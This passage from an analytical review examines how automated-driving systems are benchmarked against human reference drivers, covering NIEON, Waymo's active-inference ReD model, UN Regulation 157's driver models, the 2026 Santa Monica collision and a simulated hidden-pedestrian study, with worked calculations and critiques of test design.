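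Two such models often differ only in how much evidence they need before they react. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, describe a driver who takes evasive action once the evidence of a conflict passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes responses faster but causes more overreactions. A fair comparison therefore sets both models to the same rate of false alarms and counts the hazards each one misses. The model that misses fewer is better at telling a dangerous drift from a harmless one. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires scenes in which nothing goes wrong, and how much that rate matters on the road depends on how often such scenes occur.

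Counting collisions is also too crude when neither model could have avoided one. If a car travelling at speed v₀ has distance d to an obstacle, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a steady rate a, its impact speed v is given by:

v² = v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t)

If the calculated square of the impact speed is negative, the car stops in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, and it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car reacts after 0.2 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at 2 metres per second. If it reacts after 0.5 seconds, it hits them at 7.2 metres per second. Both count as one collision, but the car has 13 times as much kinetic energy at impact with the slower reaction.

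The average impact speed should include avoided collisions as zeros. Otherwise a model that avoids nine collisions out of ten and hits at 7 metres per second in the tenth would look worse than a model that hits at 5 metres per second in all ten. Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses two measures, one for all collisions and one for those that cause injury.

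Whether a collision was "unavoidable" depends on when the test begins. If the car that reacted after half a second had approached at 7 metres per second instead of 10, it would have stopped after 6.6 metres, more than a metre short of the pedestrian. So a test that starts when the pedestrian appears measures the car's reaction but not its choice of approach speed.

### The average driver and the attentive driver

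The average driver is the easiest human standard to measure. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

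These are strong results for overall safety, but they are weaker evidence about abnormal situations, which make up a small part of the miles driven. The comparison is also with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Waymo has therefore also used a model called NIEON, which estimates when a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict would respond. Engström, Liu and colleagues developed it because older estimates treated response time as a property of the driver. In published experiments with a braking car ahead, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and 88% of that variation depended on how closely the driver was following when the braking began. One influential set of older estimates put response time at about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a surprise.

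It can also be hard to decide when to start timing a driver's response. A driver may see a car approaching on a side road for several seconds before it becomes clear that it isn't going to give way. NIEON therefore treats a response as a change of belief. The driver starts with an expectation, such as that the other car will yield, and surprising evidence builds up against it until the driver acts. In the practical version, people mark the surprising evidence in recordings according to written rules. The researchers fitted the model to real crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers.

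The fitted relationship is a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the surprising evidence takes to build up. If the intercept were 0.5 seconds and the slope 0.7, both invented values, a driver would take 0.64 seconds to respond to evidence that builds up in 0.2 seconds, and 1.9 seconds to respond to evidence that builds up in 2 seconds. Lowering the intercept makes the reference driver faster in every situation, somewhat like choosing a quicker percentile of the population. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* explains that Waymo uses the intercept to set how strict its test is. A claim that a car beat an attentive human therefore means little unless the intercept is public.

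NIEON covers only the timing of a response. ReD, Waymo's newer reference driver, also models the choice between braking and swerving, and doesn't need people to annotate the recordings. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into a conflict. Because ReD is an active inference model, scoring planners by how closely they resemble it would favour other active inference models. Comparing their collisions in the same scenarios largely avoids this problem.

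### The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157

Some laws set a higher standard than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, according to a report for the Department for Transport by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues. They recommend more research on how to explain this benchmark.

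UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems in Europe, supplies two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. They help determine which collisions such a driver could have prevented when another vehicle cuts in, brakes ahead, or moves aside to reveal a slower one. Both models can brake but cannot steer.

The regulation's Performance model 1 uses fixed thresholds and delays. It detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for risk perception and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and then brakes hard, at 7.6 metres per second squared.

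Performance model 2 uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of danger between "safe" and "unsafe". It predicts whether the two vehicles' paths will conflict and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently for a distant risk and at up to 6 metres per second squared when a collision is imminent.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2. In each, another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both vehicles, removed the human's braking and let each model decide when to brake. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

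| Result | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The fixed delays total 1.15 seconds. In that time, a car drifting at 0.3 metres per second moves about a third of a metre, while one swerving at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.7 metres. The fixed-delay model doesn't respond faster when a situation is more urgent, as people do.

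The fuzzy model had the opposite fault, at least compared with these drivers. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Early braking isn't necessarily a mistake, because SHRP2's drivers were ordinary volunteers and a careful driver might well have braked sooner. An earlier study that Olleja and colleagues cite offers better evidence of oversensitivity. In everyday motorway traffic, the fuzzy model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

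The choice of model could change which automated systems pass. A regulator using the fixed-delay model might excuse a crash in a situation where ordinary people had avoided one. With the fuzzy model, the regulator might instead classify a crash as preventable because the model had started braking seconds earlier, at a harmless drift that even a careful person would not have reacted to.

The sample is small, two-thirds of its drivers were under 35, and the researchers left out events in which the driver was distracted or steered to avoid the other car. Because the sample contains only near-crashes, it also excludes any case in which the human failed to avoid a collision. This last exclusion probably didn't distort the comparison much, since only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original pool were crashes. So there is good reason to doubt that the fixed-delay model represents a competent driver,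 but weaker reason to think that the fuzzy model is too careful.

### The Santa Monica comparison

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

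Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the faster reaction could have spared her a serious injury. The statement doesn't name the model or give its settings.

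Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this was the wrong comparison. He thinks the figure is based on a model like NIEON, which represents how a driver reacts once a child is visible. In his view, a careful driver would already have slowed down, because a child running out from between stopped cars is not unusual near a school. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

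By a rough calculation, a car approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching the girl. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each foot travelled. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253, which is more than the 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This assumes that the car began braking at the same place and braked equally hard, and that the girl still ran out the same distance ahead of it.

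A careful person would not necessarily have been driving at 15 mph. The Waymo car was already 8 mph below the limit, and it is easy to say after any collision that the driver should have gone more slowly. Measuring how fast people drive past that school at drop-off time would give the objection a firmer basis. Video of the approach would also help, and Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release it.

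Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the nearby school and the children present (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March, and neither agency appears to have announced a finding since.

Waymo doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly either. When it introduced ReD in June, it claimed that the new model could anticipate a risk before it turns into a conflict, which is the ability Koopman found missing. The announcement did not include a new estimate for Santa Monica.

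Predictive models should be good at slowing down before a hazard appears, as the simulated active inference car did beside a stopped bus. A benchmark that starts when the pedestrian becomes visible does not reward this, and one that rewards low speed alone would favour a car that drives slowly everywhere. A fairer test would record approach speeds where someone might step out and where nobody is likely to, and would penalise unnecessary slowing.

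## Reproducing how people avoid collisions

Schumann and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology developed a collision avoidance model that Waymo calls ReD. They wanted a single model to reproduce when people react to a sudden conflict, whether they brake or swerve, and how often they crash. Earlier models had mostly covered only one type of conflict or one aspect of the response.

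The new model matched people well on most of these measures, including in a type of conflict that wasn't used to set its parameters. It also crashed in much the same situations as people, and some simplified versions crashed far less. So the study is good evidence that active inference can describe human drivers, but not that it makes a car safer.

### How the model reacts

The model scores its plans by expected free energy and repeats its cycle every 0.2 seconds, like the simulated car that slowed beside a stopped bus. That earlier agent would respond to a sudden event much faster than a person, so Schumann and colleagues added several limits that human drivers have.

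One limit is on perception. The model doesn't receive the distance and speed of the car ahead directly. It observes the angle that the car takes up in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows, an effect known as looming. If the car has width w and distance x, and the gap is closing at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about

w v / x²

radians per second. The model can't detect growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second, a threshold from earlier research on drivers. For a car 1.72 metres wide, a closing speed of 0.8 metres per second is noticeable at a distance of 25 metres. At 100 metres, the closing speed has to reach 12.5 metres per second.

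The model then predicts what the other car will do. It runs 75 guesses about that car forward in time, with random variation in its acceleration and steering. Used alone, this method would make every oncoming car look like a threat, because any of them could physically swerve across the line. The model therefore gives less weight to futures in which the other driver breaks a traffic norm:

weight = min { n₀, 2n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) }

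n₀ measures how well the car's predicted position complies with the norm, n₁ does the same for its position one step later, and n₂ for its position four seconds later. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, an earlier version of the work by Schumann, Engström and colleagues, gives a position in the proper lane a rating of 1 and a position in the opposite lane a rating of 0.02. A future in which the car stays in its lane therefore has a weight of 1. A future in which it is still in its lane but will be in the opposite lane in four seconds has a weight of 2 × 1 × 0.02 / 1.02 = 0.04. Once the car is in the opposite lane, n₀ caps the weight at 0.02 whether the car is heading back or carrying on, so the norm no longer favours either future.

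Predicting a collision doesn't make the model change its plan at once. In each cycle, it calculates how far its current plan falls short of the best possible outcome and adds a fraction of this shortfall to a running total, A:

ε = Σ [ max log P(o) − E log P(o) ]

A(new) = A(old) + λε

The sum covers the 30 steps of a six-second plan. P(o) and E mean the same as in expected free energy. The constant λ determines how quickly A grows. Until A reaches 1, the model keeps its old plan and only adds a step to the end. When A reaches 1, the model searches for a completely new plan and resets A to zero.

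Schumann and colleagues use "surprise" (ε) to mean how bad the expected outcome is compared with what the model prefers, rather than how improbable an observation was. A car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road adds almost nothing to the total surprise, because it doesn't make the current plan any worse. This deals with the problem of irrelevant surprises that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues left open.

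The published settings allow a rough estimate of the delay. If the current plan is certain to end in a collision two seconds from now, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the model scores each step after the collision at −10,000, so the last 20 steps give ε a value of about 200,000. With λ at 10^−5.95, or roughly 1.1 millionths, each cycle adds 0.22 to the total, which passes 1 on the fifth cycle, after one second. If only half of the predicted futures end in a collision, each cycle adds 0.11 and it takes nine cycles, or 1.8 seconds. Uncertainty about the other car therefore slows the response, although in a real conflict the total would grow faster as the collision got closer.

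The search for a new plan is also limited. Each plan consists of 30 accelerations and 30 steering rates. The model uses the earlier agent's sampling method, with ten rounds of 100 plans each. Schumann and colleagues intended this search to miss the best manoeuvre often, because people under time pressure miss it too. The model also delays any switch from accelerating to braking by 0.2 seconds, to account for moving a foot between pedals.

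### Braking behind another car

In one simulated run, the model follows another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 22.5 metres. The car ahead then brakes hard.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The car ahead starts to brake |
| 1.4 s | The model detects the braking and predicts a collision |
| 2.0 s | The running total reaches 1, and the model selects emergency braking |
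| 2.2 s | The model's car begins to slow down |

The total response time is 1.4 seconds, made up of 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. The car covers 21 metres in that time. The model brakes without swerving because, at this fairly low speed, slowing down reduces pragmatic value less than leaving the lane would.

At 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, braking alone might not prevent a collision. The model detected the danger within about 0.2 seconds, then braked and steered around the other car. Its first plan would have left it between two lanes for a long time, so it replanned twice more to correct its path. Even after passing the other car, it had not fully settled in the centre of a lane. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to the limited search.

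### The two conflicts used for fitting

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Simulated runs | Human data | Used to fit the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | 896 | Trends from earlier studies | Yes |
| An oncoming car crosses the centre line | 64 for each of 3 paths | 21 or 22 people for each path | Yes |
| A car turns right on red without giving way | 96 for each of 2 variants | 26 people for each variant | No |

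The 896 braking runs cover 28 combinations of speed and gap, each repeated 32 times. As in human studies, the model responded sooner when the gap was short and braked harder when there was less time left. Its response times were close to a straight line that an earlier meta-analysis had fitted to human data.

This comparison is the weakest of the three because it tests the model against trends that summarise many studies, not against people who faced the same conflict. Human data on the choice between braking and swerving were also too sparse to check the model's choices properly. The model mostly braked at low speeds and swerved, with or without braking, at high ones. Schumann and colleagues present the exact pattern as a prediction for future experiments to test. The model collided only when the gap was half a second, which is shorter than any gap in the human data.

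The data on oncoming cars are more detailed. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming car unexpectedly steered towards their lane. The car followed one of three paths:

- On the steep path, it cut sharply across in front of the participant. Most people escaped by steering towards the opposite lane.
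- On the shallow path, it only partly entered the participant's lane. People typically steered towards the shoulder.
- On the medium path, it headed straight for the participant. Most people collided with it.

The time available was the same in each case, so urgency alone can't explain why the medium path was so much worse. Johnson and colleagues attribute the collisions to uncertainty. On the medium path, there was no clear way out on either side until it was too late to take it.

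The model reproduced this pattern. It escaped towards the centre on the steep path and towards the shoulder on the shallow one, and it collided in 82.3% of runs on the medium path. In one of these runs, it first braked sharply and steered slightly towards the shoulder, because the norm made it likely that the other car would return to its lane. It replanned three more times over the next 1.4 seconds but found no way to avoid the other car, and they collided.

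People responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to turn its wheels. In the simulated version that Schumann and colleagues describe in the earlier supplement, the car took 3.3 seconds to reach the centre line, and a collision would follow 1.85 seconds later. On that timeline, people responded only 0.2 to 1.2 seconds after the car reached the line.

The model's median response times were close to the human ones, but it didn't reproduce people's tendency to steer sooner on the shallow path than on the steep one. On the shallow path, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many people on the steep path relied mainly on braking and made a final steering adjustment late. They haven't established why the model behaved differently.

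### A conflict outside the fitting

Schumann and colleagues took 12 of the model's main parameters from earlier work and tuned another 13 by hand until the model behaved like the people in the first two scenarios. This makes a close match in those scenarios weaker evidence for the model, because a model with that many adjustable parameters can fit a handful of human results for the wrong reasons.

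They therefore kept the same values for a third scenario, using human data from *Driver Response to Right Turning Path Intrusions at Signalized Intersections* (Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues, 2020). Participants in a Canadian driving simulator approached a green light, and a car from the right turned into their lane on red. In one variant, the car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, it crossed the line without stopping when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the intersection.

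Ziraldo and colleagues describe 107 drivers who each met both variants, whereas Schumann and colleagues describe 52 who each faced three conflicts, so the comparison probably uses part of a larger dataset. Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first conflict, discarding two-thirds of the events. Response times and collision rates changed significantly in later conflicts, which suggests that people had begun to expect the car and that these conflicts no longer tested how they handle surprise.

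The model again behaved much like people. It usually avoided the car that had been waiting and often hit the one that never stopped. It also responded faster to the moving car, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. It collided with the moving car slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of the participants in that variant crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model has no equivalent of distraction.

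This is the best evidence in the study. Moderate changes to λ can shift the model's response times by about a second or more, so a value that suited the first two scenarios could easily have failed in the third. The human data also came from a separate team that had published them years earlier.

However, Schumann and colleagues wrote a new norm for the intersection, which made the model expect the turning car to give way. The norm was an obvious choice, but when they removed the norms, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision. So although the parameters weren't fitted to this scenario, a norm written specifically for it helped produce the human-like crashes.

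Some settings also changed between versions. The earlier version covered only the first two scenarios and scored leaving the road at −5,000, while the published model scores it at −15,000. Schumann and colleagues also changed how the norms work, which could explain the new values, and they state that they did not use the intersection data for tuning. In a stricter test, the researchers would publish the final settings before anyone ran the new scenario.

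The human samples are also small. If 13 out of 26 people crash, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, so a model that is wrong by 15 percentage points could still appear to match. The model's response times also varied less than people's, probably because it represents a single driver with fixed habits. To show that the model can represent a population, researchers would need to run it with a range of settings and check whether both the median and the spread of its response times match people's.

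Finally, each scenario has only one other car, in plain view. The result is good evidence that the model can handle a new conflict of this kind, but we can infer little from it about how the model would handle a busy junction with several road users, some of them hidden.

### What each part contributes

Schumann and colleagues also ran seven ablations, each removing one part of the model. Some had modest effects. Without the pedal delay, the model braked about 0.2 seconds sooner. Without looming, or with looming but no detection threshold, it responded too quickly to a car braking far ahead, though its behaviour in the other scenarios hardly changed.

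Removing other parts had a large effect on collisions:

| Version | Medium path | Shallow path | Car that never stopped at the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.3% collided | 6.3% collided | Often collided |
| No accumulation of surprise | Fewer collisions | Mostly collided | No collisions |
| No random variation in predictions | No collisions | No collisions | No collisions |
| No traffic norms | Fewer collisions | More collisions | Almost no collisions |

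The version without accumulation replanned in every cycle, so it reacted as soon as it detected a change. This helped at the intersection, but on the shallow path it braked so early that it came to a complete stop and could no longer move sideways out of the way by the time the other car's course was clear. On the other two paths, stopping early left enough room for the oncoming car to pass in front.

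Schumann and colleagues also gave the full model ten times as many plans to choose from. Its collision rate on the medium path fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. The 82.3% figure doesn't match a whole number of collisions in 64 runs, so the exact values deserve some caution, but a drop of 30 points is too large to be chance. On the shallow path, the rate fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, a difference of about two runs in 64, which could easily be chance.

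So a model can become safer in these scenarios by becoming less like a person. Searching more plans is an especially clear example, because it makes the model better at finding a way to avoid a collision without changing its predictions or preferences. The larger search would suit a company building a planner, if its computers could run it in time, but not a researcher trying to explain why people crash.

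The traffic norms are harder to judge because they also prevent false alarms, which the three conflict scenarios don't measure. In a test from the earlier version, an oncoming car stayed in its own lane throughout. The full model drove on normally in 19 of 20 runs. Without the norms, it braked, moved towards the edge of the road, or did both.

#### An earlier result from car-following

An earlier study of a simpler task had already found that models that drive more like people do not necessarily drive more safely. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) compared an active inference model with a rule-based model and two neural networks that imitate human driving. They used 1,254 recordings of cars following one another on a Chinese highway. Some of the test recordings came from the lanes used for training, and others came from lanes in the opposite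 direction, where traffic was faster and less dense.

The active inference model predicted drivers' accelerations better than the rule-based one in both sets of lanes. It was also more accurate than the two neural networks in the familiar lanes and about as accurate in the new ones. Wei and colleagues then let each model control a simulated car behind a recorded one. The simpler neural network stayed closest to the human drivers' positions, and the active inference model was second closest.

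The rule-based model was the worst at predicting what people would do, but it never hit the car ahead. The other three sometimes did in the familiar lanes, and the active inference model's collision rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. None of the models collided in the new lanes. These results show that the model that best predicts human behaviour isn't necessarily the safest, but the comparison covered only routine traffic, so it provides little evidence about emergencies.

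#### What this means for a reference driver

Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful, competent human driver, but the published study doesn't establish that standard. Schumann and colleagues tuned the model to match what participants did, including their collisions, without selecting for careful driving. If the published settings served as the benchmark, a robotaxi that hit the oncoming car on the medium path would usually do no worse than the reference driver. That might be a fair standard for a very difficult conflict, but the tenfold search shows that better planning can avoid many of these collisions.

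Waymo also says ReD is fully automated, without hand-coded rules, and could therefore run on thousands of scenarios. In the published version, Schumann and colleagues wrote the relevant norms for each scenario by hand. They say the model could derive norms from a map instead, but they avoided this to save computing time. The published model also doesn't account for darkness, bad weather or a driver's limited field of view, and its looming calculation applies only to objects straight ahead. Waymo's internal version may have solved some of these problems, but readers can't confirm this from the published results.

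### The small role of information

Removing epistemic value from the score significantly changed only response times behind a braking car. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the score could be reduced to pragmatic value alone. The model would then be conceptually similar to model predictive control that plans from uncertain beliefs, a method engineers already use.

As in the earlier example of braking or continuing, every plan reveals about the same amount about the other car, so epistemic value can't change which plan ranks highest.

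Schumann and colleagues reply that epistemic value does matter when visibility is limited. In further simulations of such cases, it substantially affected the model's behaviour, and it also made the earlier agent edge sideways to see past the bus. They add that real drivers can sound the horn, flash their headlights or move slightly to one side to find out what the other driver intends. Modelling this would require other cars to react, which they don't in this study. But Schumann, Engström and colleagues extend the approach to two interacting road users in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*.

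This is a reasonable defence of keeping epistemic value in a general model of driving. But it means the match with human collision avoidance can't count as evidence for the information-seeking part of active inference. Schumann and colleagues conclude that all the mechanisms they removed are important for capturing how people avoid collisions. Their results support this for accumulation, prediction noise and norms, but much less for epistemic value.

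### Why an early swerve can look better afterwards

The version without random variation in its predictions avoided a collision in every run on all three incursion paths, the best result in the study judged on those runs alone. It predicted only one future path for the oncoming car, so it found a gap early and steered into it, usually towards the opposite lane.

Schumann and colleagues warn that this verdict depends on knowing what the other car did next. If the oncoming driver had noticed the mistake and steered back, the early swerve could have put both cars in the same lane. Johnson and colleagues similarly point out that a human driver who waits may be indecisive, or may be sensibly keeping two escape routes open until it is clear which one is safe.

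An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An oncoming car has crossed the line and will either continue across or return to its lane. A driver who immediately swerves towards the opposite lane avoids a collision if the car continues but hits it if it returns. A driver who waits half a second sees which way the car is going, but has less room and crashes 25% of the time in either case.

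| Share of oncoming cars that return | Early swerve: collisions | Waiting: collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% |

An early swerve looks perfect in a test where no oncoming car returns to its own lane, but it is clearly the worse policy in a test where 40% of them do, even though the driver behaves the same way in both.

The same mistake can affect judgements about a single real collision. Investigators who watch the recording know that the other car kept going, and they can easily find a swerve that would have avoided the collision. Whether the driver should have chosen that swerve depends on what else the other car might have done, how likely each possibility was at the time, and what the swerve would have led to in each case. Severity also matters, because braking in a straight line may fail to prevent a collision but make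 it less serious, while a failed swerve can put the car in the path of someone else.

The oncoming car never steered back in the Leeds experiment or in the simulations based on it, so no driver could be penalised for swerving too soon. A fairer comparison would include cars that return to their lane about as often as they do on real roads. Estimating how often that happens requires recordings of cars that drifted over the line and went back without incident, which a collection of crashes would leave out.

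## Whether active inference causes the improvement

In a few studies, an active inference agent drives the car. The most impressive result comes from a simulated street where a bus-sized obstacle hides a pedestrian. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, by Kai Chen, Yuyao Huang and Guang Chen of Tongji University, compares an active inference agent with three others over 600 runs each. The active inference agent hit the pedestrian in 5.3% of its runs, compared with 27.5% for a reinforcement learning agent, 41.3% for a rule-based one and 82.2% for a purely reactive one.

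Those gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But the agent differs in several ways from the systems it was compared with, and most of its advantage seems to come from a strong prior belief that somebody is behind the bus, which could be built into any planner.

### Keeping a hidden pedestrian in mind

The car starts 25 metres before the bus, travelling at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian waits out of sight near the far end of the bus and starts to move when the car comes within a set distance, which varies from 10 to 25 metres. The pedestrian's top speed is between 4 and 8 metres per second, which is a run or a sprint.

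Chen and colleagues extended Engström and colleagues' agent, which slowed beside a stopped bus. Their version uses 100 particles, or guesses, which differ in whether there is a pedestrian and, if so, where they are and how fast they are moving. A Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, keeps a bell curve for the position and speed in each guess. Guesses that include a pedestrian start with 80% of the total weight.

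The researchers added two mechanisms, one of which deals with a side effect of waiting. The agent moves each imagined pedestrian forward in time, and some of them step out from behind the bus. When the car sees nobody, the agent uses Bayes' rule to lower the weight of those that should have appeared. If that is half of them, the agent's belief in a pedestrian falls from 0.8 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. If the same thing happens again, it falls to 0.5, although the car still can't see behind the bus.

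The "conditional reset" keeps the agent from losing its belief that a pedestrian may be hidden. Whenever the agent detects no one and an imagined pedestrian's hiding place is still out of view, it moves that pedestrian back there. In the one example Chen and colleagues show, an agent without the reset lost its belief entirely, sped up and hit a pedestrian who came into view after about 4.2 seconds, while an agent with the reset slowed down in time. They don't report collision rates with and without the reset, so its overall effect is unknown.

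The other mechanism, "hypothesis injection", affects only the agent's planning, not its belief about the pedestrian. In 30% of its particles, the agent makes the imagined pedestrian surge forward, reverse or freeze. It then looks for a plan that scores well on average across these abnormal moves and the normal ones.

The agent scores plans by expected free energy, with a simplified epistemic value. If p is the share of the belief in which the car will be able to see a pedestrian at a given moment, the epistemic value for that moment is

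H = − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

While the bus blocks the whole view, p and H are both zero. Once the car can see the whole area, p is 0.8 and H is 0.50. Plans that reach a clear view sooner therefore score better, other things being equal.

### Results for five kinds of pedestrian

The reactive agent uses a similar planner but responds only to pedestrians it can see. The rule-based agent does the same but also slows to a fixed low speed near the bus. The reinforcement learning agent has a memory of past observations but no explicit internal model. Each agent met each kind of pedestrian 120 times, with random variation in details such as starting position and speed.

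| Pedestrian's behaviour | Active inference | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates, stops and steps back at random | 3.3% | 59.2% | 15.0% | 63.3% |
| Starts slowly, then rushes | 15.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 100% |
| Turns back halfway | 7.5% | 35.0% | 20.8% | 67.5% |
| Stops in the road | 0.8% | 16.7% | 10.8% | 80.0% |
| Rushes out when the car is close | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 100% |
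| All runs | 5.3% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 82.2% |
| Average time to pass | 8.7 s | 4.2 s | 7.8 s | 6.5 s |

The active inference agent had the lowest collision rate for every kind of pedestrian, tying with reinforcement learning on the last. Chen and colleagues conclude that it beat the other agents on both safety and efficiency, but it was the slowest of the four. The passing times leave out runs that ended in a collision, so each agent's time covers a slightly different set of encounters.

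### How much the prior belief explains

Chen and colleagues also varied the belief that the agent starts with, leaving the rest of the agent unchanged:

| Initial belief in a pedestrian | Collisions | Average time to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The active inference agent would have come second to reinforcement learning if it had started with a belief of 0.2, the value Engström and colleagues gave their agent. With an initial belief of zero, it did only slightly better than the reactive agent.

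Setting the belief to zero also disables other parts of the agent, so the result doesn't show that the belief alone causes the improvement. The agent no longer imagines pedestrians who might surge or freeze, and it has no uncertainty to resolve, so the epistemic value is zero as well. The result shows that this agent achieves little without the belief, but not how well the belief would work in a planner without active inference.

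Two other pieces of evidence suggest that a planner with the same belief and the same penalty for collisions would work quite well even if it attached no value to information. Chen and colleagues describe slowing down early as the main way their agent stays safe. Engström and colleagues found that in their own simulation, when the car could only drive straight, this slowing was "driven solely by maximizing pragmatic value". The car slowed because it predicted a possible conflict, and driving forward would eventually let it see behind the bus. Only the sideways move for a better view depended on epistemic value, the value of gaining information. A planner without epistemic value should therefore slow down too.

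With a belief of 0.4, the agent took about as long to pass as the rule-based agent but collided in 12.0% of runs instead of 41.3%, so slow driving alone doesn't explain why it is safer. Some of that difference probably comes from having a belief, which lets the agent plan around a possible pedestrian instead of slowing by a fixed amount.

In the experiments, the researchers set the belief by hand. For a real car, they propose using a separate model that interprets images and text to set it, for example by giving a high probability when the images show a bus stopped at a crosswalk. Much of the car's safety would then depend on how well that model estimates the risk, which the study doesn't test.

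### A pedestrian behind every bus

The appendix that describes the simulation lists the five behaviours but no runs without a pedestrian. So the true probability of a pedestrian was 1, and the test could only favour more pessimistic beliefs. Of the four beliefs the researchers tried, 0.8 was the closest to the truth.

The study's definition of success has the same effect. The "pass rate" is the percentage of runs in which the car avoids a collision, and a run ends after 15 seconds. A car that stopped short of the bus and stayed there would presumably have passed every time, and only the average passing time would reveal a problem.

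The simulation by Engström and colleagues, by contrast, never included a pedestrian. Neither study can show whether an agent's caution suits the actual risk, because that requires runs both with and without a pedestrian.

Pessimism may still be worth the delay. Raising the belief from 0 to 0.8 added 2.2 seconds to the average passing time and cut the collision rate by about 70 percentage points. If a pedestrian ran out from behind one bus in 1,000 (an invented figure), then 1,000 passes would take 37 minutes longer in total and avoid about 0.7 collisions, which most people would accept. At one bus in a million, avoiding the same 0.7 collisions would add about 600 hours, and each unnecessary slowdown would risk a rear-end collision. The delay could also differ from 2.2 seconds when no pedestrian is behind the bus, because these times come only from runs with a pedestrian.

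### Imagined moves that match the test

The three injected moves closely resemble the pedestrian behaviours in the test. A surge resembles suddenly rushing, reversing resembles turning back, and freezing resembles stopping in the road. The hesitant pedestrian combines stopping and reversing, and the pedestrian who runs out late surges from a standing start. The agent therefore plans for roughly the same behaviours that the simulator produces.

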